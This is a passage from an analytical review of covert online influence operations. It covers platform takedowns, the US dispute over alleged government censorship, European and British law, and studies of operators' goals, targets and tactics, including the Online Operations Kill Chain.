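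Later that year, the Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, was paying teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post messages in support of Donald Trump. Many posts used the same or similar wording. The teenagers posted at least partly from their own accounts and did not disclose the arrangement. The group replied that this was activism by real people who believed what they wrote, and nothing like a Russian troll farm.

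That defence covers only part of what Facebook found. In October 2020 the company removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the network. Many of the accounts used stock photographs and posed as right-leaning Americans from around the country. Others were what Facebook called thinly veiled personas, with names that varied slightly from those of the people behind them. In 2018 a few had posed as left-wing voters. These accounts failed the identity test. A teenager who posted the same text from their own account would have passed it, but would have failed any test that requires people to say who is paying them.

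Sincerity is a poor guide in both cases. The teenagers may well have believed every word, and some Bloomberg organisers may have been planning to vote for somebody else. Readers can't check either of these things, but they can use a disclosure such as "I work for the campaign".

The sums are larger for professional commentators. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to evade the law on registering as foreign agents. According to the indictment, they channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which reporters identified as Tenet Media. Tenet, founded by the conservative commentator Lauren Chen and her husband, Liam Donovan, hired well-known right-wing commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, and published their videos. Prosecutors said the commentators had been told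 that the money came from a rich European investor, "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. Pool, Rubin and Johnson said that they were victims and had controlled what they said.

If the indictment is right, the commentators passed the identity test, since all of them appeared as themselves and most had held their views for years. The sponsor used a false identity, which deceived the speakers as well as their audience. The case fits the definition of an information operation well because it involved a plan, a strategic goal and concealment, but it doesn't fit a rule based on fake accounts. The penalties came largely from outside such rules. A later article in the Columbia Journalism Review reports that Turning Point USA and Blaze TV dropped Chen, and that Chen and Donovan left the United States.

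Domestic sponsors also conceal their role. In August 2025 Wired reported that Chorus, a programme backed by the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large Democratic-leaning non-profit, was paying liberal influencers up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could say about the funding. Chorus's defenders said the influencers decided their own content. American election rules require campaigns to report what they pay influencers, but don't require influencers to tell their audiences. The programme involved no foreign state or false names, and few researchers would call it an information operation. It still does poorly on the tests of Yadav and colleagues, which are based on whether the audience can see who is behind a message.

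### A real movement under a "social harm" rule

In September 2021, ten days before Germany's federal election, Facebook removed just under 150 accounts, Pages and Groups on Facebook and Instagram run by people associated with the Querdenken movement. Querdenken (roughly "lateral thinking") had organised large protests against Covid restrictions. Gleicher, who announced the decision, said that the people involved had used both authentic and duplicate accounts to post and amplify health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Much of the material promoted the idea that the restrictions were part of a plan to strip citizens of their rights.

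The Querdenken network clearly coordinated, but it mostly did not use false identities and its members were open about their cause, so Facebook's usual rule on inauthentic behaviour did not fit. Facebook instead used a new rule against "coordinated social harm", which applied to tightly organised groups of mostly authentic users who worked together to break the company's content rules repeatedly and cause harm, on the platform or off it. The company also stopped users from sharing the group's web domains, but it did not ban all Querdenken content.

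The practical argument for the rule is that a platform that deletes inciting posts one at a time will lag behind a group that plans its posts together. But the rule gives up the main advantage of looking at behaviour, because applying it required Facebook to decide which statements about public health were harmful. Based on those decisions, Facebook removed a political movement's accounts shortly before an election. It did not publish all the removed posts, so outsiders could not judge how much of the network had broken the rules. In the table, Querdenken belongs in the same cell as the union. Deception about the speakers played little part in the removal, so if it was justified, the justification has to come from incitement and the other content violations.

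### No Unite the Right 2

Sometimes one event contains both genuine political organising and deception. In 2018 a Facebook Page called "Resisters" created an event named "No Unite the Right 2 – DC". It called for protests in Washington in August against a white nationalist rally, the successor to the violent one in Charlottesville a year before. The people who ran the Page misrepresented who they were. They invited the administrators of five genuine Pages to co-host, and these activists, unaware of the deception, posted details about transport, materials and locations. About 2,600 people marked themselves as interested and more than 600 said they would attend.

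On 31 July Facebook removed Resisters and 31 other Pages and accounts, and disabled the event. It did not attribute the network to anyone at the time, though it noted that a known Internet Research Agency account had been an administrator of the Resisters Page for seven minutes. Local organisers objected, correctly, that the protest was theirs and that real people in Washington were organising it. The protest went ahead, and the counter-demonstrators vastly outnumbered the couple of dozen white nationalists who came.

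The identity test clearly separates the Page, which failed, from the co-hosts, who passed, but it does not settle how to treat the event page, which both had made. By deleting the event page, Facebook ended the deceivers' part in the protest, but it also removed the activists' logistical information and let their opponents dismiss the protest as a Russian invention. Leaving the page up would have kept a fake organisation as a host. Meta's present policy allows it to remove operators and leave up a community they infiltrated, which would probably allow a better outcome, such as handing the event to its genuine co-hosts.

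The case also shows the risk of drawing conclusions about a cause from the operators who attach themselves to it. The fact that someone deceitful had created the event page did not make opposition to the rally any less sincere.

### Vague terms and private discretion

evelyn douek, a legal scholar who studies how platforms regulate speech (and spells the name in lower case), made the best-known criticism of the whole category in a 2020 article for Slate, *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* Coordination and authenticity, in douek's account, are matters of degree. The term sounds like a technical finding, but somebody at the company has to decide how much coordination is too much and which kinds of pretence count, and outsiders can rarely see how they decided.

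That same summer, teenagers on TikTok and fans of Korean pop music reserved places at a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, and urged others to do the same. They coordinated their actions and misled the campaign about who wanted to come. Hardly anyone called this an information operation, which is defensible, since they were ordinary users having fun at a politician's expense. But a government could describe its opponents' pranks in the same terms that Facebook uses for troll farms.

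The platforms have three answers. They say that they judge behaviour, so an investigator's opinion of the politics shouldn't matter. They also publish cases. Introducing Facebook's report on milder deception in 2020, Gleicher said it was meant to help the public understand "gray areas" where acceptable and deceptive behaviour are hard to tell apart, which concedes part of douek's point. Finally, they argue that operators could use an exact definition to learn what to avoid. Facebook made a similar argument to legislators, saying that laws naming particular tactics leave loopholes.

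The last of these has some force, because operators do adapt. But companies publish only the cases they acted on, and outsiders cannot examine the ones they let go. The Bloomberg suspensions also support the criticism. Two companies looked at much the same conduct in the same month and reached opposite decisions. Each could explain its decision under its own rules, but a campaign manager would have struggled to know in advance what was allowed.

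Independent review would help more than clearer wording. A term like "inauthentic" will always need judgement, as "negligent" does in law. Courts make that judgement tolerable by hearing both sides and giving reasons that others can check.

### The American dispute over censorship

In the United States, the debate over where to draw the line shifted to the people drawing it. Critics say government agencies and universities used the search for foreign operations as a pretext to suppress citizens. Researchers reply that they studied rumours and deceptive accounts, reported some of them to platforms, and had no power to remove anything.

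Most of the dispute concerns two organisations. The Global Engagement Center (GEC) was a State Department office responsible for countering foreign propaganda and disinformation. The Election Integrity Partnership was a consortium that the Stanford Internet Observatory and three other research groups formed to track rumours about the 2020 election. It accepted tips from election officials, civil society groups and the GEC, and logged each matter as a "ticket". Its analysts sometimes told platforms about posts that appeared to break the platforms' rules.

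Shellenberger (2023), a journalist, put the critics' case to Congress, testifying that the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had created the partnership and had been the "center of gravity" for much of the censorship. RealClearInvestigations' *Documents Shed New Light on Feds' Collusion With Private Actors* (2023) concludes that the partners set up the consortium to fill a gap in the government's ability to deal with election rumours, and so let the department do covertly what it could not do openly. The article relies partly on Renée DiResta, then the Stanford observatory's research manager, who had described the gap and had spoken of "unclear legal authorities" and "very real First Amendment questions". FIRE, a free-speech organisation, recounts an earlier version of the allegation, which the outlet Just the News published in 2022. That version named Charlie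 Kirk, Sean Hannity, Fox News and the New York Post among those whose posts platforms had labelled, blocked behind a warning or removed.

Another part of the case is that the First Amendment gives Americans the right to receive foreign propaganda, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) reminded the State Department in a letter about the GEC. The principle goes back at least to Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people write to the post office before it would deliver communist literature from abroad. This argument holds even if analysts never make a mistake, because an official who correctly identifies a post as Russian still has no authority to stop an American from reading it.

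The critics won politically when Congress ended the GEC in December 2024. *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, published by the same House committee, attributes this to the committee's investigation. Also in December 2024, Paul (2024), the incoming chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the State Department to preserve the centre's records while his committee investigated whether the centre had violated the First Amendment. The Stanford observatory has also closed.

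On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents on X that she presented as proof that the GEC, whose mandate covered only foreign propaganda, had wanted to act against Trump supporters and had outsourced the work to the partnership. DiResta (2026) responded in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*. DiResta helped lead the partnership and so has a stake in the outcome, but the main figures can be checked against the tickets, which a House committee released in 2023.

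The partnership handled 639 tickets within its remit, and the GEC had submitted 15 tips, 13 of which named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT or Sputnik. The partnership's analysts raised nine of the tips with technology companies and ignored six. Across the whole project, platforms took no visible action on 65 per cent of the web addresses the partnership reported. They labelled 21 per cent, removed 13 per cent and put 1 per cent behind a warning. DiResta says the removals were mostly for plain violations such as phishing and fake official accounts.

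Rogers also gave a much larger number, 475,581 tweets, which comes from a table in the partnership's final report. The table estimated, after the election, how widely each rumour had spread. The number measures reach, so it is not evidence of suppression, and if anything it shows that people could read the tweets.

One ticket gives Rogers more support. It concerned leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. The GEC analyst who filed it wrote that they had found the tweets while looking for foreign amplification, could not investigate further because Americans might be involved, and thought foreign proxies were likely to pick up the story. Three days later the analyst filed another ticket, reporting that Sputnik had done so. The analyst did not ask anyone to remove anything. Still, an official who was not allowed to examine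 domestic speech passed it to a group that was. Whatever came of it, this is a small instance of what the critics object to.

The record on CISA is similar. A Poynter fact-check (2022) found that the partnership was set up in consultation with the agency, and that the idea came from four Stanford students interning there. The partnership said that Trump administration lawyers had reviewed and approved the arrangement. "Created" overstates CISA's role, but the critics are right that a government agency was involved from the start.

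The courts have not found a censorship scheme. A federal appeals court, in the case that became Murthy v. Missouri, dropped the State Department from an injunction because it saw no sign that GEC officials had flagged particular content for censorship. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs in that case lacked standing, so it never ruled on whether officials had gone too far. DiResta reports that a court dismissed Hines v. Stamos, a suit against the partnership's researchers, in 2026, after years of discovery had failed to show that the partnership caused the plaintiffs' posts to be censored. These outcomes leave the critics' central claim unproven, but they don't establish that every contact between officials and platforms was proper.

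Documents that Senator Rand Paul's committee released in December 2026 are more awkward for the government (McAfee, 2026, *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'*). In May 2020 Mark Lenzi, a State Department official, listed more than a dozen Twitter accounts as controlled by the Russian government and asked for the list to go to Twitter "as disinformation accounts to be deleted". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence forwarded it to the FBI, and an agent sent it to Twitter. There is no public evidence that Russia controlled any of the accounts. One of them was FoiaFan, whose owner says that Twitter never suspended it.

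The partnership does not appear in that chain of emails, and Trump appointees ran all the agencies that do. Even so, the episode is close to what the critics describe. An official mistook a pseudonymous critic for a foreign operation, or at least called the account one without publishing any grounds, and asked for it to be deleted. The Supreme Court allows officials to persuade private companies but not to coerce them, and a request from the FBI is uncomfortably close to that line. A platform makes the same error about identity when it removes an organic account as fake.

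The two sides disagree less about foreign accounts under false names than their language suggests. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) describes the "censorship-industrial complex" as a far-right conspiracy theory that has shaped the second Trump administration's policy, and includes the search for foreign agents posing as American voters among the work that critics have mislabelled. But when X announced in August 2026 that it had acted against suspected Chinese accounts that posted about data centres, Rogers welcomed it as "counterspeech and exposure". In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), DiResta answers that platforms and the Stanford observatory used to do exactly this. The observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, and the platforms, not the researchers, decided what to take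 down.

Domestic speech remains in dispute. As DiResta argues, a researcher who tells a platform about a false rumour that a real American is spreading is exercising free speech. The same report looks different when a government office supplied the tip. The partnership could have kept government tips separate from its own reports with little loss, since few tips came from the GEC, and doing so would have removed much of the critics' case.

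### What European and British law reach

European legislators have mostly regulated platforms rather than speakers. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to elections and civic debate and to take reasonable steps against them, but it does not ban information operations. Platforms must consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services adds to those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian presidential election, and a year later fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once marked a verified account.

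These duties apply to both foreign and domestic operations. The Act also addresses some of douek's criticism, because a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally give reasons, consider a complaint and let the user take the dispute to an outside body. An organiser in the position of the Bloomberg staff would have had those rights in Europe. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, deals with hidden sponsors by requiring paid political messages to carry a label naming who paid.

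Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime. A person commits the offence if they engage in prohibited conduct for a foreign power, or to benefit one, and either intend that conduct to have an effect such as interfering with a political process or are reckless about whether it will. Prohibited conduct includes misrepresentation, which can mean misrepresenting one's identity or purpose, or presenting information misleadingly even when some or all of it is true. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a priority offence, so platforms must take proportionate measures against such material.

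The offence doesn't require a network, so a lone impostor working for a foreign government could commit it with one account, though Meta's rule would not apply. A British troll farm working for a British party would fall outside it, even if it used many false names. Union members and pseudonymous critics don't commit it unless they misrepresent something on a foreign power's behalf, or break the law in some other way while serving one. Prosecutors must also prove the foreign link, and either intent or recklessness, to a criminal standard, which is far higher than the standard a platform must meet before removing a network.

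## Domains, goals and targets

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour no longer depends on a network's purpose, but researchers who compare operations have to consider it. Three of the six elements that Seckin and colleagues list deal with purpose: an operation's domain (its subject), its goal and its target audience. The domain is usually clear from the posts, but the goal is harder to identify because sponsors rarely state it.

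### Domains

Most catalogued operations are political, partly because of who compiled the catalogues. Twitter's public datasets covered only accounts the company could link to governments, and Meta reports scam networks in a separate chapter on fraud. Operations also address other subjects. Accounts linked to the Chinese state have attacked a virologist who blamed a Chinese laboratory for Covid-19, and Russian accounts have tried to discredit footage of Russian losses in Ukraine. In both cases the operators were serving a government, so a subject such as health is weak evidence of the motive.

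Energy is a recent addition to the domains of information operations. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American electricity prices, the strain on the power grid and the profits of data-centre companies. As DiResta points out, X did not disclose what the rest were doing. The 200 may have been a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation.

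*Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) treats commerce as a separate domain that includes fake reviews, reputation management and financial scams. In a "pump and dump", for example, accounts promote a cryptocurrency so that its holders can sell at a higher price. These schemes are coordinated and deceptive, but most have little to do with public debate, so they only marginally fit the usual definition.

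### Commercial spam and political flooding

Spam can serve a political purpose without containing any political claims. If thousands of accounts post rubbish that contains the name of a massacre, people who search for the massacre will find the rubbish first. Researchers call this flooding. To tell it apart from ordinary commercial spam, they need to know both the content of the posts and which searches would return them.

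Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, applied both checks to Chinese-language accounts on X. They started with every post from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's classifier had labelled as Japanese, then selected accounts that had posted at least 13 times and used almost no kana, the syllabic characters that Japanese mixes with Chinese ones. After stripping emoji, links, user names and spaces from the posts, they counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

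The most common text, roughly "an opportunity to make money", appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them had matched exactly before the stripping.

The procedure identified 734,173 coordinated accounts, or 69 per cent of the Chinese-language accounts, which had produced about 495 million posts. In a one-month comparison, 63 per cent of Chinese-language accounts met the criterion, compared with 11 per cent of Japanese-language ones. The typical coordinated account was active for less than two days. X had suspended 97 per cent of the coordinated accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22 per cent of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. This difference supports the method but does not prove it right, because X does not publish its reasons for suspending accounts.

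Ichikawa and colleagues then had a language model sort the texts into nine categories. About 30 per cent of the posts had no recoverable message, 24 per cent concerned everyday topics such as the weather, 23 per cent offered ways to make money, and 18 per cent consisted of praise and good wishes. Political claims made up 0.038 per cent, which is still about 188,000 posts. The sorting rules favoured politics, because a text that promised profits and also blamed a government counted as political. Two human coders agreed only moderately with the model, but using their labels would have lowered the political share only to 0.035 per cent.

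To test for flooding, the researchers examined a surge that began on 13 November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The Chinese authorities restricted information about the attack, so they had a motive to bury discussion of it abroad. But on 8 November X had also changed how it pays users, from a formula based on advertisements shown among the replies to one based on likes, replies and reposts by paying subscribers. Before counting anything, the researchers drew up a narrow list of words for the attack and a broad list that added the names of the city and an airshow held there that week.

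| Share of text posts during the surge that contained | Coordinated accounts | Other Chinese-language accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the attack | 0.001% | 0.316% |
| Those words, the city or the airshow | 0.074% | 0.475% |
| Words about X's payments | 2.379% | 0.330% |

Only three of the coordinated accounts' 207,534 text posts mentioned the attack. Posts can't bury search results for words they don't contain, so this is good evidence against flooding. The posts' vocabulary fits the payment change better, although the timing alone can't show that the change caused the surge. Posting by the other Chinese-language accounts also rose about sevenfold that day, so X's classifier may have begun labelling more Chinese posts as Japanese. Ichikawa and colleagues call the finding tentative.

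A second surge began on 25 May 2025 and coincided with no identified event or policy change. Daily posts rose from 85,000 to 953,000 overnight, and more than a third of the posts in the following weeks contained the word "opportunity", a word used in the same kind of money-making offers.

Most reactions to the coordinated accounts' largest posts came from other coordinated accounts. Posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary reached furthest, drawing around 40 per cent of their reactions from outside the Chinese-speaking population.

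The results apply to crude repetition in one part of X. The method misses operators who vary their wording or write mainly in Japanese. The flooding test covers a single event. A high proportion of spam does not rule out a state sponsor. Ichikawa and colleagues cite Graphika's 2019 account of a political operation that hid state messages inside a spam-like network.

### Goals

Six goals recur in the documented cases, and one operation may pursue several of them.

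**Promoting a position** is the simplest goal. In its August 2026 report, Meta describes a Russian network that promoted the incumbent government of the Central African Republic.

**Attacking a person or group** may be meant to discredit or silence them. In October 2019 Daryl Morey, then general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. In the following week, thousands of accounts affiliated with China flooded him with hostile replies, and an apology followed.

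**Deepening division** means backing opposing sides. Linvill and Warren point out that the Internet Research Agency's right-wing personas used #IslamKills and its left-wing ones #PoliceBrutality, and both attacked moderates. The agency also ran at least 55 accounts that posed as news feeds, mostly for American cities. They shared real local stories but chose ones that made the world look dangerous far more often than the original outlets did.

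**Distracting** people means giving them something else to talk about.

**Drowning out search results** makes a subject harder to find without addressing it. Before the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, activists used #GenocideGames to connect the event with China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Accounts affiliated with China put the same hashtag on tens of thousands of posts, many about unrelated matters.

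**Building an audience for later use** can look harmless for months. Meta's August 2026 report describes freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, who targeted France and seven African countries. To avoid the rules on political advertising, they first attracted genuine followers with patriotic advertisements that had no political content, then put political posts in those followers' feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed their Pages. During the first stage, nothing in the advertisements would have revealed the goal.

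### Distraction by Chinese officials

The best evidence for distraction as a goal comes from China, where many people believed that the government paid citizens 50 cents a post to argue with its critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this belief with leaked emails from 2013 and 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. Workers had emailed in copies of their posts to claim credit for completing assignments, so the researchers had 43,757 posts they knew were fabricated.

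Almost all the people who wrote the posts were government employees, and the researchers found no sign that anyone received 50 cents or any other fee per post. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The researchers estimated that about 80 per cent of the whole archive was "cheerleading", such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The public had been accusing the wrong people of belonging to the 50-cent party, as 65 per cent of the posts by accused users were arguments or taunts.

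The workers might have reported only their cheerful posts, so the researchers also collected everything that 498 of the named accounts had published on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Only 6 per cent of it was argumentative. They then looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties, choosing those that interacted with the county government's page and had ten followers or fewer. Cheerleading made up 64 per cent of these accounts' posts. As a check, the researchers messaged the suspected authors, without identifying themselves as researchers, and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59 per cent said they did, compared with 57 per cent of known authors and 19 per cent of ordinary users.

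King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They scaled up from the archive to Zhanggong district (154,216 posts), then used the number of internet users to extrapolate to Jiangxi province (10.65 million) and the country. The estimate assumes that Zhanggong is typical. It also uses two different counts of internet users in Jiangxi, about 20 million for the provincial total and 14.68 million for the extension to China. Using the first count throughout would give a national figure of about 328 million, which is the same order of magnitude but shows that the estimate is not precise to three digits.

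The researchers inferred that the posts were meant to distract. They came in bursts, some of which followed unrest. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the office circulated three popular posts about the violence at 5.30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. It instructed workers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events".

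This is persuasive for Shanshan, but only two of the eight largest bursts followed violence. Others fell on holidays, party meetings and similar occasions that a propaganda office would mark anyway. King and colleagues reply that officials also consider protests likely around holidays and meetings. They acknowledge that they can't establish what caused every burst or how much the posts distracted people.

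### How goals and constraints lead to tactics

Linvill and Warren use a model to explain why operators with different goals enter different conversations. They assume that operators always try to change how prominent an idea is, either by working on the idea itself or on competing ideas.

| | Work on the idea itself | Work on competing ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Make it more prominent** | Russian personas spread extreme views in the United States in 2016 | Russian accounts undermine reports of Ukrainian successes in March 2022 |
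| **Make it less prominent** | Accounts affiliated with China flood #GenocideGames | Accounts linked to China change the subject to a critic's motives |

Russia had few victories to advertise in Ukraine, and this constraint led its accounts to attack Ukrainian claims instead. Some published fake fact-checks that "exposed" a doctored image as Ukrainian propaganda. Metadata showed that the same person had made the doctored image and the fact-check at the same moment.

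In the formal version, each idea has a strength, and its prominence is its share of the total strength of all ideas on the topic. Operators compare the value they place on an idea with the average value of the topic, weighted by prominence. They gain by strengthening ideas worth more than the average and weakening those worth less. It is worth strengthening an idea *i* when

(uᵢ − ū) × aᵢ(1 + α) / S > c

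Here uᵢ is how much the operator values the idea's prominence, ū is the average value, aᵢ is how easily the idea can be influenced, S is the total strength of the topic and c is the cost of the first unit of effort. The term α, between 0 and 1, measures how much harder it is to weaken ideas than to strengthen them. For weakening, the condition becomes (ū − uᵢ) × aᵢ(1 − α) / S > c. The operator therefore gains most from effort on small topics and on ideas that are easy to influence.

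Operators who want to reduce the attention an idea receives can weaken it directly or strengthen its competitors. Suppose that the virologist Li-Meng Yan's allegation that a Chinese laboratory created the Covid-19 virus competes with four other ideas of equal strength, and so has 20 per cent of the attention. If operators halve its strength, its share falls to 11 per cent. To get the same result by strengthening its competitors, they would have to double the strength of all four. On these numbers, a direct attack looks far more efficient.

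But Fox News and the New York Times had already covered Yan's claim, which made it hard to weaken (a low aᵢ and a high α). The pandemic was also an enormous topic (a high S), so a few thousand posts about the origin of the virus would have changed little, whereas #GenocideGames was small enough to flood directly. Operators therefore promoted a different story, that Yan and her backers were stirring up hatred of Asians. They joined an already busy conversation by posting #StopAsianHate alongside #LiMengYan. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found tens of thousands of such tweets from April to June 2021.

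The model also predicts that operators will put the most resources into quality when promoting an idea they care about, and will use lower-quality material to weaken other ideas. This fits the contrast between the Internet Research Agency's carefully maintained personas and the junk posts about the Olympics.

The model is less useful as a test. The smear against Yan attacked the claim's source, so it could equally count as a direct attack on the claim, which would move the case to another cell. The values that operators place on ideas are also inferred from what they did, so the model can fit nearly any behaviour after the fact. Linvill and Warren present it mainly as a way to formalise an intuition, and say that estimating it properly would require data that platforms seldom release on who saw which messages. The model also covers only a single period, so it can't represent operators who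 gather an audience now to use later.

### Targets

In *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* (2017), Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard found organised social media manipulation in 28 countries. Every authoritarian regime in their sample targeted its own population, and only a few also targeted foreigners. Almost every democracy ran campaigns aimed at foreign publics, while political parties targeted domestic voters.

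That pattern describes 2017 better than the present. Russia, Iran and China now head Meta's list of countries of origin, and their networks often target foreign audiences. In August 2026 Meta reported a cumulative total of at least 135 targeted countries and 81 countries of origin. Meta counts a country however small the network, so the totals measure how widespread operations are, not how intense.

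Many operations target an audience narrower than a whole country. Before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, a Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, promoted the "Strong Armenia" party to voters there and to the Armenian diaspora in Germany, France and the United States. One of its personas, probably AI-generated, was "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Iranian operators posed as nurses and women's rights advocates and posted in local activist groups in Africa.

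The audience can be even smaller. A Russian network made videos to influence legal proceedings over an extradition request involving the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, where only a few officials would decide the outcome. Cases like Yan's show why researchers should distinguish the person under attack from the audience. The posts were about Yan but were meant for people who might otherwise have believed the claim, whereas Morey was both the subject and an intended reader.

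### Operations by democracies

Most research on information operations has concentrated on authoritarian states. The main exception is research on covert American campaigns that Twitter and Meta removed in July and August 2022. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analyses the accounts, which targeted Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The accounts promoted the interests of the United States and its allies and criticised Russia, China and Iran.

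The accounts used the same methods as their adversaries, including computer-generated faces, sham news outlets and hashtag campaigns. What they posted about tracked American policy. The Central Asian group, which wrote almost entirely in Russian, praised American aid and was most active around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Afghan group was most active around the US–Taliban agreement of February 2020 and before the American withdrawal in August 2021. The accounts drew little attention, with the average tweet receiving 0.49 likes. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military.

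Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could not say who ran the covert accounts. In November, Meta (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military" and listed twelve countries the network had focused on, including Somalia and Yemen. By then, The Washington Post had reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its clandestine operations.

The approach seems to have changed since. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) identified seven newer news sites that she links to the Pentagon through shared code and a military contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, which buys their advertisements. She cautions that this does not prove who directs the content. DiResta, who co-authored the 2022 analysis, found no sign that these sites relied on fake personas for promotion. Their main X accounts still received more than 67 million views, apparently through paid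 promotion.

One site, Entorno Diario, was aimed at Latin America. About 70 per cent of the 553 articles that DiResta recovered mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none seemed to portray China's role in the region favourably. She checked 42 articles more closely and found one major factual error. The selection of stories makes it fairly clear that the site aimed to turn readers against China's role in the region. Whether it was an information operation depends on how much concealment the definition requires, since the newer sites disclose American government funding in general terms but do not name the military.

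### When the goal is unclear

Analysts usually infer goals from content, but the same content can serve different goals. A post about electricity prices may serve a government that wants to slow down American data centres, a contractor that has to deliver a number of posts, or an operator who wants the account to look American. OpenAI found what looks like part of the network that X later reported, and linked it to a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. Such a company may care more about satisfying its client than about American energy policy. The Zhanggong workers also had reason to produce posts they could report to their superiors. Internal documents like the leaked emails are the best evidence of goals, but they rarely become public.

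The scheme also assumes that a network has one sponsor with consistent aims. Meta's August 2026 report describes an Israeli influence-for-hire network that probably worked for several clients. It posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia. A few of its bots were also active around New York's mayoral election. Assigning the whole network a single goal would be a mistake. Analysts can instead record a goal for each audience, though they may be unable to match the audiences to clients.

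Sponsors may also work together. Wang and colleagues found accounts linked to thirteen different states replying to, mentioning and reposting one another on Twitter between 2011 and 2021. For ten of the thirteen states, the timing of these interactions differed substantially from that of interactions within the state's own operation. They interpret these contacts, such as those between Cuba and Venezuela, as strategic cooperation. But they assumed that every interaction between two state-linked accounts was coordinated. Cuban and Venezuelan operators who supported the same causes might well have reposted each other without any agreement between their governments.

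## Tactics

Investigators can observe the traces that an operation's tactics leave, but they often have to infer its goal. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) therefore leave strategic goals out of their Online Operations Kill Chain, which sorts these traces into ten stages. In computer security, a kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, and defenders can disrupt the attack by breaking one step. Nimmo and Hutchins based their version on cases that Meta's threat investigators handle, so it also covers espionage, fraud and harassment.

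| Stage | What operators do | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Obtain accounts, email addresses, websites or offices | The Internet Research Agency (IRA) rented offices in Saint Petersburg in 2013 |
| Disguising assets | Make them look authentic | Iranian spies posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor |
| Gathering information | Study targets and topics | The IRA tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
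| Coordinating and planning | Agree who does what | An anti-vaccine network in France and Italy trained people on the messaging app Telegram |
| Testing defences | Find out what platforms catch | Russian military intelligence sent test phishing emails in 2016 |
| Evading detection | Get round filters, repeatedly | The anti-vaccine network wrote "vaxcin" for "vaccin" |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Post without trying to reach anyone in particular | A Russian operation put a blog post about European politics on a forum about Pakistan's civil service |
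| Targeted engagement | Put content in front of chosen people | An Iranian operation used hashtags about Scottish independence |
| Compromising assets | Take over other people's accounts or information | The Ghostwriter operation reached social media accounts through hacked email |
| Enabling longevity | Survive removal | The Chinese operation Spamouflage gave a removed persona's name and picture to other accounts |

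Operators may skip stages. "Engagement" here means any attempt to interact with outsiders, even if nobody responds.

Nimmo and Hutchins give a hypothetical example of how investigators could use the list. A network registers its accounts with an unusual email provider and gives them computer-generated faces. If investigators search for that combination, they may catch the next batch of accounts before any of them posts.

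### An Iranian network from creation to return

In the last quarter of 2025, Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts that it traced to Iran. The operation had probably begun on X in 2024, where dozens of fake American personas shared one another's posts. When it expanded to Meta's platforms, it mainly targeted English speakers in the United States. A smaller, earlier part had targeted Arabic speakers in Iraq. Meta says that such operators use clean devices and proxy servers to hide their location. It still found signals linking the accounts to individuals in Iran, but has not published them.

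The operators divided the accounts into two types. "Creators" had elaborate personas. One posed as an American political scientist with a doctorate, another as a women's rights campaigner, and a third as an Albanian satirical cartoonist. Each had a backstory and several AI-generated photographs. The operators also invented a media brand, "Insighted 360", and mixed political posts with general news. "Amplifiers" were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts.

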